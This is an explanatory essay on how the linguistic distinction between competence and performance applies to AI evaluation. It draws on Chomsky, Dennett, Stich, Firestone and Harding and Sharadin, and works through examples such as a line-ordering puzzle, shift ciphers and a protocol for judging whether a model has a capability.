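# Competence and Performance in Evaluating AI Models

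## What competence and performance mean

Competence and performance are terms from linguistics and cognitive science that researchers now use to interpret tests of AI models. Performance is how well a system does on a task, by some standard of success. Competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 to separate what speakers know about their language from what they say, and psychologists later used it to compare adults with infants and humans with other animals. The distinction matters for AI because a test score measures performance, while the people who run the test usually want to know about competence, which they tend to call capability.

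A score from October 2026 illustrates the gap between competence and performance. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on puzzles about people standing in a line. The model received a shuffled list of facts about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and had to say whether the person at one end of the line was in front of the person at the other. The lines ranged from 4 to 1,024 people. GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the puzzles correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

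The model could have done better. GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% in a setting where it answers at once, but 99.9% on the same questions with its reasoning effort set to high. Even the higher score depends on the choice of questions. On a separate batch of lines with 2,048 people, the model at high effort scored 94.0% on one wording and 65.0% on another with the same meaning.

It is also unclear whether the model did what the puzzle was meant to measure. A single fact is enough to solve it, though the obvious method is to chain the facts together from one end of the line to the other. The questions always concern the two people at the ends, and each of them has only one neighbour. If Amy is at an end and is in front of Bob, she is in front of everybody. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut themselves, and accept that a right answer does not show that the model reconstructed the line.

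### The parts of a test

GPT-5.4 is a language model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that such models learn by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it, or more precisely the next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

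The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. An evaluator can therefore check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "the keys are on the table" than to "the keys is on the table" without asking it a question about grammar. Asking the model which sentence is grammatical is a different test and may give a different result.

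The prompt is the text evaluators give the model. It may contain only the question, or it may also include instructions and a few worked examples, which are similar questions with their answers. Before answering, the model may write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. This accounts for the difference between the two scores above. GPT-5.4 generated an average of about 2,050 reasoning tokens per question at high effort and none in the other setting.

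A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models. The score depends on both the model and the conditions it was tested under: the prompt, how the software picks tokens, any tools the model can use, and the amount of computation it may use. Headlines usually report only the model's name and the percentage.

### Knowing a language and using it

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky defined competence as the speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of the language in actual situations. He held that linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and never runs out of memory, loses attention or makes a slip. Performance would directly reflect competence only for this ideal speaker, because real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan.

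Chomsky's examples include sentences that the rules of English permit but nobody would say. One contains the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". With a pencil, a reader can work out that the students recognized a boy and the boy pointed out a man. Chomsky called such a sentence grammatical but hardly acceptable. The rules assign it a structure just as they do for easy sentences, but it overloads memory, since the listener has to keep two unfinished clauses in mind while taking in a third.

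Placing one phrase in the middle of another makes a sentence harder to follow, and the sentence seems to be harder still when the two phrases are of the same kind. Limited memory explains the first effect but not the second. So Chomsky suggested, as a plausible guess, that the listener has a separate procedure for each kind of phrase and has trouble starting a procedure while already running it. He could make this guess only because he had a grammar that specified which sentences a listener with unlimited memory would understand. He held more generally that the study of performance can go only as far as the understanding of competence allows.

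Chomsky also warned against a misreading that he thought had become persistent. A grammar is not a model of the speaker. It specifies which structures belong to which sentences, and is silent on the steps by which anybody produces or understands them. (Linguists call a specification of this kind a competence theory, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later applied the term beyond language.)

### A definition without "knowledge"

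Chomsky's wording is hard to apply to language models because it relies on the word "knowledge", and people dispute whether models know anything. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates the distinction without that word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

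For Chomsky, native speakers cannot really lack competence in their own language, because the grammar describes whatever they have mastered. In the restatement, the experimenter chooses the standard, and the system may have no capacity to meet it. Anyone testing a model is in this situation, so the choice of standard is part of any claim about the model's competence.

The phrase "ideal conditions" also needs care. Suppose the right answers on a test happen to be very common tokens. A model biased towards common tokens would score very well, and conditions would in one sense be ideal, yet the model would lack the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in the journal version of *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, changed the phrase to "fair testing conditions" to exclude this sort of luck. Conditions are fair, they explain, when the mechanisms behind the ability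 can operate without hindrance from auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure outside the ability under test. This is an improvement, but evaluators still have to decide what belongs to the ability before they can say whether conditions were fair.

Performance can differ from competence in two ways, which Millière and Rathkopf illustrate with two students. One cheats and passes a test without knowing the material, and the other knows the material but fails out of anxiety. The line puzzle may involve some of both problems. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model's direct answer to mental arithmetic, and a chain of thought to working with pen and paper. On that comparison, GPT-5.4's score of 77.1% for direct answers understates what it can do when it writes out its reasoning. Its score of 99.9% with a chain of thought may overstate how much it chains facts together, if it has found the shortcut.

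*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written form of computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's 2025 keynote at the NeurIPS conference, describes a study that encountered both problems. Models solving grid puzzles sometimes produced the right grid but stated the wrong rule. When the puzzles were presented as images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid.

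According to Millière and Rathkopf, people who study language models use the distinction between competence and performance almost exclusively to discount successes, on the grounds that a model may pass a test without having the ability being tested. When a model fails, these researchers tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Psychologists who study humans worry about both inferences, from success to ability and from failure to inability. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the asymmetry comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in machines, but they argue that the opposite bias doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Cameron Buckner made a related complaint in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, that critics examine a machine's results closely but seldom examine how people chose and scored the human results used for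 comparison.

Millière and Rathkopf observe that critics who invoke the distinction mostly do so to explain away a model's success, but they don't give a count of papers. Mitchell makes almost the reverse complaint, that nearly all studies of benchmark performance report only accuracy and don't check how the model got its answers. Both can be true, because much benchmark reporting ignores the distinction and treats the score as the ability. The textbook treatment has become more balanced. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) teach that one test result, pass or fail, doesn't settle whether a model has a capacity.

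### Fair comparisons between humans and machines

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of humans and machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Firestone wrote that the idea almost never appeared in the literature on such comparisons, although researchers who study infants and animals could hardly work without it. Firestone focused on failures and what a strange mistake tells us about the system that makes it, whereas most earlier discussion was about what a machine must do to count as humanlike.

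A model or animal can fail a task even when it has the competence being tested. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used a measure that does not depend on hands, and found that infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Apparently infants do expect things to fall. Working around a physical limit can also give better evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack linguistic competence.

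Firestone asked for "species-fair" comparisons of this sort between people and machines, and drew three guidelines from experiments on image recognition. The first is to place human limits on the machine. Image classifiers of the time were known for changing their answers when a picture was altered in ways no human could see, which looked like proof that they processed images very differently from people. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues added a model of the human retina to the front of the classifiers and searched for alterations that would still fool them. The resulting pictures also fooled people, at least at a brief glance.

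The second guideline is to place the machine's limits on humans. For example, classifiers confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot describe a pattern as stripes on a swirling background. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a similarly restricted choice, and the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

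Giving people and machines the same task can be unfair, so the third guideline is to fit the task to each. People can recognise an object in a small crop of a photograph down to a critical size, below which their accuracy drops sharply. When experimenters tested classifiers on crops chosen to suit human vision, the classifiers' accuracy seemed to decline gradually. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose crops to suit the classifier, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

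One difference remained after this treatment. Nine networks of a kind then standard in image recognition stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial. Firestone took this to be a deep difference, like Nim's failure with syntax. So his proposal does not excuse every machine failure, but it requires anyone who attributes a failure to a missing capacity to either run a test that accommodates the machine's limitations or argue that those limitations do not matter in that case.

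### From comparison to specification

Firestone wanted to know whether machines resemble human minds, so human behaviour is the natural standard for his question. Evaluators of language models often want to know instead whether a model can do a certain job at all, and they may not be comparing it with humans. They need another way to describe what success without interference would look like.

The distinction between competence and performance may not carry over from humans to AI models. Millière notes that psychologists can attribute many human errors to temporary conditions, such as a lapse of attention, and can control for these in an experiment. An unsuitable prompt or a poor method of extracting the model's answer can also hide what a model can do, but he does not consider this quite the same as Chomsky's gap between competence and performance. He finds a closer parallel inside the network,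 where one learned mechanism may carry out a computation correctly while another interferes with the output. If he is right, an evaluator who only varies the prompt may never find out which failures do not reflect a lack of competence.

A second difference from linguistics is the source of the specification, the statement of what a system would do at a task if nothing interfered. Chomsky could check a proposed grammar against the intuitions of native speakers, often his own, and he insisted that any practical test of grammaticality must agree with those intuitions too. Nobody has comparable intuitions about what a language model can do, so the specification has to come from the task. Jiang and Zhai start from the rule that governs an ordering and require correct answers for lines of every length and for every equivalent wording, so a single failure counts against the model. An evaluator with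 a more forgiving idea of ideal conditions could attribute most of the same failures to interference. What a score means therefore depends heavily on the specification, and most benchmarks come without one. Should such a specification guide how evaluators build capability tests and interpret the results?

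## Dennett's competence theory

Chomsky's grammar is a theory of one ability, the command of a language. Daniel Dennett proposed a similar theory for anything whose behaviour people can predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The theory specifies what such a system ought to do given those beliefs and desires, but not how it does it. Dennett's first example, in 1971, was a chess-playing computer.

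### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the next move of a computer opponent in a game. From the physical stance, the player starts from the present state of the machine's circuits and applies the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be impractically long. From the design stance, the player ignores the electronics, reads the program and follows its instructions to see which move they produce. The prediction will be right unless the machine breaks down.

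By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player's best hope was the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and predicting that the computer will make it. The player assumes that the machine is working and that its design is good enough to find the best move.

Such a prediction depends on what goals and information the player takes the computer to have. For instance, if the program has information about its opponent's weakness for trading knights for bishops, its most rational move may not be the textbook move. Dennett granted that these predictions are precarious. The player may not be good enough at chess to find the best move, and the program may have a flaw that nobody could foresee by asking what would be rational. He thought programmers deserved credit for how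 often the method worked.

Dennett calls anything that people can explain and predict in this way an intentional system. The definition doesn't require the system to really have beliefs. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the design stance when rewriting its program. A decade later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the bolder claim that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Someone testing a model's abilities can use the intentional stance without accepting that claim.

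### What a system ought to believe, want and do

The rules of chess settle what counts as a good move, but most behaviour has no such rules, so Dennett needed a general way to work out what would be rational. His essay "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981) gives three rough principles. A system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the most practicable ways of meeting them. It does whatever would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires. The philosopher Stephen Stich quotes these principles in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a critique that first appeared in 1981.

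The "ought" is not a moral one. Dennett turns the first principle into a working rule, which is to attribute to a system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A person who watched somebody load a gun knows that it is loaded, and will have a hard time persuading anyone that they didn't know. The same person probably doesn't know the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers in the room, because it doesn't interest them, though it would be easy to find out. False beliefs need a special explanation. A man in a bar who believes there is a snake on the next stool may be hallucinating, but he still has many true beliefs about where he is and what a stool is.

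Dennett starts by assuming that a system is perfectly rational and revises downward as circumstances require. A perfectly rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself. Nobody could list all those consequences, but a person predicting what the system will do next only has to consider the few that are relevant.

The puzzle about people standing in a line shows how this yields a specification. The model's information is the shuffled list of facts. If its goal is to answer correctly, the rational answer is the one that follows from the list, and an evaluator can work that out without knowing anything about the network. But the evaluator has to assume the goal. Dennett observed that when a prediction about a person fails, people first wonder whether they were wrong about what the person knew or wanted, and only later question the person's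 rationality. Similarly, a wrong answer from a language model may mean that the evaluator was wrong about the model's information or goal, or that the model did not respond rationally. This is one reason some definitions of a capability refer to what a model would do if it "tried".

Dennett expected logic, decision theory and game theory to develop into a full theory of what a system ought to believe and want. He called this intentional-system theory and, according to Stich, knew how little of it existed.

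### A specification without a mechanism

Dennett used two imaginary robots to show how little the theory implies about a system's internal workings. Their makers want both robots to act like a woman called Mary. The first, Ruth, has internal processes that follow Mary's as closely as one likes. The second, Sally, gives the same outputs as Ruth for the same inputs, but her program computes them by a quite different method. Anyone who can predict Mary's actions from her beliefs and desires can predict the robots' actions by attributing the same beliefs and desires to them. As Stich puts it, the three are indistinguishable when viewed from the intentional stance.

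Dennett added that Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's, so the two are alike only at the level of ordinary descriptions of what they do. This matters for testing because two systems can fit the same specification and still make different errors, which may be the best outward evidence that their programs differ.

Two models could differ on the line puzzle as Ruth and Sally do. One might reconstruct the whole line while the other takes the shortcut, and both would answer every question about the two ends correctly. But the ordering rule also covers people in the middle of the line, where the shortcut would fail. A test based on a specification that doesn't describe the mechanism can still reveal a difference in mechanism, provided the test samples enough of what the specification covers.

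Dennett's theory is a competence theory, like Chomsky's grammar, because it doesn't specify the internal processes that produce behaviour. Dennett saw a practical advantage in this. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), he recommended the intentional stance to researchers who study animals, as an interim way to describe behaviour without committing too early to a model of how the animal processes information. He illustrated it with vervet monkeys, whose behaviour looks like communication.

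Similar ideas were circulating at the time. In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) notes that it became commonplace in cognitive science to describe a system at three levels, though he considers the division misleading. The vision scientist David Marr published the best-known version in 1982, using a cash register as an example. The computational level describes what the register does, which is addition, and why that is the right operation. One reason is that the order of the goods should not affect the bill. The algorithmic level describes a procedure, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying. The third level is the hardware, which could be gears or transistors. Also in 1982, the computer scientist Allen Newell described a "knowledge level", at which one predicts that an agent will choose an action if it knows that the action leads to one of its goals.

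Newell's knowledge level is very close to the intentional stance, since both describe a whole agent with goals. Marr's computational level usually describes a single task, so it suits capability tests better. An evaluator testing whether a model can add needs a definition of addition, not a theory of everything the model ought to believe.

Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", prominent in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), refers to doing something well without understanding it. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and a calculator gets sums right without knowing what a number is. Dennett uses "competence" to mean actual success and contrasts it with understanding, whereas Chomsky had contrasted it with performance. Whether a model understands arithmetic is therefore a separate question from whether it can do arithmetic despite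 a bad score.

### Stich's objection

People make mistakes, and a theory of ideally rational agents seems unable to account for them. Stich based his critique on this point. Suppose an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends the craft into a spin. We might ordinarily explain this by saying that the computer was down and he made a slip in working out the setting by hand, or that he forgot to allow for the pull of a nearby asteroid even though he could see it through the window. But a perfectly rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so neither explanation makes sense if "belief" means the belief of such a system.

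Dennett had said that when a prediction about someone fails, people first look for something that person didn't know or didn't want. Stich replied that this isn't what people do. In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

Stich then based an objection on Dennett's admission that the assumptions behind intentional explanation put the prediction of lapses "in principle beyond its scope". Psychologists were by then finding predictable errors in human reasoning and describing them in terms of what people believed and inferred. Stich argued that this whole field would become incoherent if Dennett's notion of belief replaced the ordinary one.

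Some lapses make people doubt that the usual explanation applies, and Stich used two factory workers to show which ones. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to halt an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically imply an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a warning, but the theorem needed to derive it is proved only six months later, so nobody blames him for missing it. Otto's simpler job includes ordering an evacuation when a red light flashes, but when it flashes he does nothing. If he says he knew the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but never thought to order the evacuation, people will reject the excuse and look for a hidden motive. According to Stich, people readily accept failures of reasoning that they can imagine in themselves, and ordinary talk of beliefs stops working only when the failure is too strange.

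Stich found two responses in Dennett's writings to the gap between ideal agents and people, and thought that Dennett wavered between them. On the "hard line", Dennett keeps the ideal and plays down the gap. When the gap becomes too large, one gives up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. On the "soft line", Dennett admits that the gap is large and describes a range of imperfect systems, each with specified defects of memory or reasoning. Researchers can then find out by experiment which imperfect system best predicts a given person or species.

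Dennett had sketched the soft line as the task of finding, for each system, the right set T of transformations that lead from some of its beliefs to others. T would contain every valid inference for an ideally rational system, and it is smaller for an actual one. It cannot be empty, because something that never drew a conclusion would not be an intentional system.

Dennett doubted that anyone could justify a choice between the two extremes. He argued that writing a permissible level of error into the theory of belief would be like adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves counts as legal. People do make illegal moves, but that is no reason to change the rules.

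The comparison is a good argument against treating a pass mark of 90% as part of the definition of an ability, but it doesn't work well against the soft line. Such a pass mark does resemble the tolerance rule, because it specifies how many errors are allowed but not which ones. A theory of an imperfect reasoner is more specific. If a player can look only three moves ahead, the theory predicts, without changing the rules of chess, that the player will fall into deep traps and avoid shallow ones.

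In a passage that Stich quotes from "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology", Dennett later conceded that people correct their predictions with generalisations learned from experience, and insisted only that this lore rests on a framework of norms. He had already granted that people predict lapses in everyday terms, for example that an opponent will forget about a knight once the queen has moved. He thought that a rigorous version of such a prediction would become one made from the design or physical stance.

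Dennett took up the lemonade stand in "Making Sense of Ourselves", another 1981 essay. If a customer points out that the boy has given the wrong change, people expect him to be surprised, apologise and hand over the missing coins. In expecting this, they treat him as a rational agent who wants to give the right change. The slip is harder to describe, because there may be no particular false belief that would have made it rational to give the wrong change. To explain it, one has to move to the design stance and look at how the boy does his sums.

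This reply is fairly convincing, and it fits what an evaluator does with a specification. The change is wrong only by the standard of arithmetic, so Stich needs that standard too when he says the boy made a mistake. But the standard cannot show what kind of mistake it was. Stich supposes that the boy can't yet do such sums reliably, which is a judgement about competence, whereas the astronaut who forgot the asteroid may be excellent at calculation. An ideal calculator would have avoided both errors, so comparison with the ideal doesn't distinguish a missing ability from a lapse. For that, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as a pattern of errors, a second test under easier conditions or knowledge of the mechanism. The evaluator also has to decide which limits count as interference, because the ideal doesn't settle that.

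### Why expect near-ideal behaviour?

A specification can serve as a standard even for a system that never meets it, but predicting that a system will come close to the standard requires a further reason. Dennett found one in natural selection. He imagined travellers who find things moving and multiplying on a distant planet. However much these creatures differ from humans, if natural selection has shaped them, they must respond to common events in ways that generally help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can therefore work out what the creatures need, what dangers they face and what information would be useful to them, and predict that they will act accordingly. For the chess computer, the programmers' skill takes the place of natural selection.

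Stich answered that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that has become ill from one food may benefit from treating every similar food as poisonous. Most of its new beliefs will be false, but if it has plenty of other food, the mistakes do it little harm and the caution may save its life. He added that an invalid way of reasoning can still give the right answer in the usual surroundings. Similarly, a shortcut in a benchmark works as long as the questions keep their accidental regularities.

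Dennett could avoid both difficulties by defining rational behaviour as whatever natural selection favours. Stich thought this would give up too much, because people could no longer use logic and decision theory to predict what an animal would do. They would have to study its body, surroundings and history in detail, and the intentional stance was meant to allow predictions without that kind of knowledge.

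The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, also disputed the link to evolution, though he agreed with Dennett on much else. People attributed thoughts to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. In his view, attributing thoughts to an animal is justified by how it behaves across a range of actual and possible environments.

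Bennett made this into a test, which he called the unity condition. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so there is no reason to say that it wants food and thinks it can get some. Another animal might find food in many ways, in response to sights and smells that have nothing in common except that they signal food. Its behaviour forms a single pattern only if it is described as getting food, and this justifies explaining it by what the animal wants and thinks. The condition also allows for error, since the animal may be in a situation that only resembles one where food is available.

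The unity condition applies well to language models because it doesn't depend on how the behaviour arose. If a simple cue in the text predicts all of a model's right answers, the cue explains them. But if the questions it answers correctly share nothing except the rule being tested, the evaluator has a reason to describe the model's ability in terms of that rule, though it is hard to be sure that no cue was overlooked.

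Stich wanted to drop ideals altogether. He doubted that anyone knows what it means to say that an organism ought to have a certain belief. Ought a frog to believe that there is a fly to its right, or only that there is food there? Ought Descartes to have believed his own theory of vortices? Stich proposed instead that people measure others against themselves. When a speaker says that someone believes it is raining, the speaker is saying that the person is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to say "It is raining" sincerely.

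His doubts have less force for a narrow task such as arithmetic, because we can say what 17 times 23 is without deciding what a model ought to believe about the world. They have more force for a task such as writing a good research report, where experts may disagree about the standard. The alternative he proposed, comparing the system with ourselves, also has a weakness when the system is a machine. By his own account, the comparison works for familiar failures but fails when errors are strange, and language models often make errors that no person would.

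### The task a language model was trained on

A language model gets its abilities from training, rather than from evolution or line-by-line programming. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe two main phases of this training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token of existing texts, which rewards plausible continuations but puts no direct pressure on the model to represent the truth. In the second, called fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the developers adjust the model to give more responses like those rated highly.

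In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues proposed in *Embers of Autoregression* that researchers should understand language models through the problem they were trained to solve, which is autoregression, or predicting text one token at a time. A model trained this way should do best where the task, the question and the correct answer are all common in text, even on tasks where how common they are shouldn't matter.

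They tested the idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks, including decoding a shift cipher. In this cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and the reader shifts it back. The procedure is equally easy whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 2.

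Probability theory helps explain how this could happen. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to the probability of the coded message if that answer is correct, multiplied by the probability of the answer before anyone sees the message.

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

If a reader has mastered the cipher, the first number on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. The second number, the sentence's prior probability, then makes no difference, and the reader can decode rare sentences as easily as common ones. Suppose instead that the reader's grasp of the cipher is slightly imperfect, so that the first number is 0.99 for the correct answer and 0.01 for a wrong one that looks similar. If the correct sentence has a prior probability of one in a million and the wrong one has a prior probability of one in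 a thousand, the products are 0.00000099 and 0.00001. The wrong sentence therefore comes out about ten times as probable as the correct one.

A perfect predictor of text would therefore not make these errors, at least where the prompt makes clear that a correct decoding comes next. The errors come from combining the goal of prediction with an imperfect grasp of the cipher. This account is an example of Stich's soft line because it starts from an ideal, adds a specified defect, and predicts which messages will cause errors. A tolerance of *k* errors would not predict which messages those are.

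The GPT-4 figures are out of date, but a later model showed the same pattern. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering. It did much better in many cases, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. Newer models have improved a great deal. GPT-5.4's uneven results on two equivalent wordings of the line puzzle show that irrelevant features of a question can still affect a model's answers, but the difference may not be due to how common each wording is, since wordings can differ in many other ways.

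A model trained to predict text need not rely on shallow methods. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to give high probability to legal moves. The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and the probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares. The ideal of predicting the next move and the ideal of playing legally coincide here because the lists contained legal games. On ordinary text, the ideal of prediction can differ from the ideal of correctness, because the text is full of mistakes that a good predictor should expect.

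An evaluator can therefore take either the test task or the training task as the ideal. To find out whether a model can decode messages, the evaluator should use the cipher as the standard, because the correct answer may be an unlikely sentence. The training history is more useful for choosing which messages to test. A test that used only common phrases and a shift of 13 would have missed most of GPT-4's errors.

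## What it means for a model to have a capability

In the cipher tests, GPT-4 did much better on messages with likely answers than on those with unlikely ones. The task's specification determines which answers are right, but not how many a model has to get right, or under what conditions, to count as able to decode a shift cipher. Official definitions leave this open too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them, but doesn't explain what "can" means.

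In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) tried to answer the title's question with an idea from the long debate about human abilities, that a person can do something provided she would do it if she tried. To apply this idea to language models, they had to say what counts as trying for a system that may have no intentions.

### Why simpler definitions fail

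Harding and Sharadin build up to their definition through simpler ones, each of which fails on some counterexample. Most of the counterexamples concern Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To test him, someone must choose vases to show him and decide what counts as a correct verdict. Each vase is a query, just as each pair of numbers is a query in a test of two-digit addition, where the correct answer is their sum. Queries can be badly chosen. Yuan vases, for example, would test Kevin's ability to spot Ming forgeries only if Yuan and Ming vases were similar enough. Evaluators call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Harding and Sharadin set this question aside and assume the queries are well chosen.

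Having an ability must involve succeeding reliably, not just once. To show this, they imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from the whole vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any text that a language model has produced. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of giving a particular ten-token answer is one in 10^50, and nobody would say that it can answer questions. How reliably a model must succeed depends on the ability, since even one instance of hate speech may be too many.

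A model can have an ability without succeeding reliably under the conditions of a particular test. Defining ability as reliable success under those conditions ignores the distinction between competence and performance. A model doesn't lose an ability when a different prompt lowers its score, just as a person doesn't lose one when dim light makes them perform worse. The prompt and the sampling method are among the background conditions, which are everything around the model that evaluators hold fixed during a test.

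An obvious fix is to require reliable success under some set of background conditions, not necessarily those of the test. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people who build and test models use this definition, whether or not they would put it that way. But under this definition, coincidental success can count as a capability. If Kevin has memorised all the vases and their labels, he will get every one right, but only because he recognises those vases. He could also succeed by separating worn vases from well-kept ones, if the worn ones happen to be the forgeries.

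Their example for a language model is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that follows the instruction gives the right sum without adding. The prompt is a background condition that evaluators may choose freely, so they could put the right answer into the prompt for every question, and the model's success would not be a fluke. Under the repaired definition, any model that can copy a number would then count as able to add.

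If Kevin's rule about wear gave the right verdict on every possible vase, Harding and Sharadin would say that he can detect forgeries by means of that rule, since they do not insist on a proper method. A coincidence occurs when what the system is doing and what the evaluator is testing give the same answers on the test but would give different answers in some other cases.

### Trying and succeeding

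Their own definition keeps the search over background conditions but counts only cases where the model is trying to do the task. A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across queries, the model succeeds at the task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

They call an output of this kind a case of the model trying to do the task, though their argument doesn't depend on the word. The description only has to predict what the system does, as with Dennett's attribution of beliefs. A model can try and fail, so the condition doesn't presuppose success.

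How would an evaluator tell whether an output is directed at addition? Harding and Sharadin propose a perturbation test, which means changing the input and watching the output. It has two parts:

- When the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, the output should change.
- When the evaluator changes something irrelevant to the task, the output should stay the same.

A model that answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57 should give a different number when 24 replaces 23, but still give 57 when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model told to output 57 fails the first test because it gives 57 whatever the numbers are. Harding and Sharadin also consider a prompt that tells a model to answer every question with a random number between 50 and 60. The model might answer 57, but its answer would probably change if the evaluator wrote "plus" instead of "+".

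A model can satisfy both parts without trying to add. If it multiplied the numbers however the question was worded, its output would change when 24 replaced 23 and stay the same when only the wording changed. Harding and Sharadin do say that an evaluator has to look for changes to the input for which the rival explanations imply different outputs, and here one is easy to find. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 leaves the sum at 57 but raises the product from 782 to 792. The evaluator therefore needs to predict how the output should change under each explanation, and a specification of the task supplies the prediction for one of them.

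The definition and the test together give a protocol of five steps:

1. Choose a way of generating queries and scoring answers, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps for each.
3. Run every query through the model.
4. Apply a test of trying, fixed in advance, to every output, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
5. If under some set of conditions the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain, conclude that it has the ability. If there is no such set, conclude that it lacks it.

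The conclusion at the last step is weaker when it is negative. One good set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, but the definition covers every possible set, and evaluators can try only several. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a similar observation, that it is particularly hard to make sure a system lacks a capability, because much depends on how skilfully people ask for it. (Trying many sets also raises the risk of a lucky result, which is a statistical problem for the design of tests.)

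### Four hundred discarded answers

An invented example shows how much the fourth step can matter. A model does 1,000 additions and gets 630 right, so its raw score is 63%. The evaluator perturbs every question and finds that 600 of the outputs pass the test of trying. Of these 600, 570 are correct. After discarding the other 400, the evaluator has a conditional score of 570 out of 600, or 95%. The two scores fit together as follows:

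63% = (60% × 95%) + (40% × 15%)

The 15% is the model's success rate on the discarded outputs, 60 out of 400.

If 95% counts as reliable, this model can add. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what happened in the other 400 cases. If the model declined to answer and recommended a calculator, those cases provide little evidence about its ability to add. But if they were all the sums that involve carrying a digit, the model has shown only that it can add when there is nothing to carry, and 95% is its score on an easier task than the one the evaluator meant to test.

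An evaluator who doesn't know how the model would do on the 400 sums it didn't try can still put limits on its overall success rate. If the model had tried every sum, it would have got at least the same 570 right and at most 970. Its success rate on the full set would therefore be between 57% and 97%, which is a much weaker claim than 95%.

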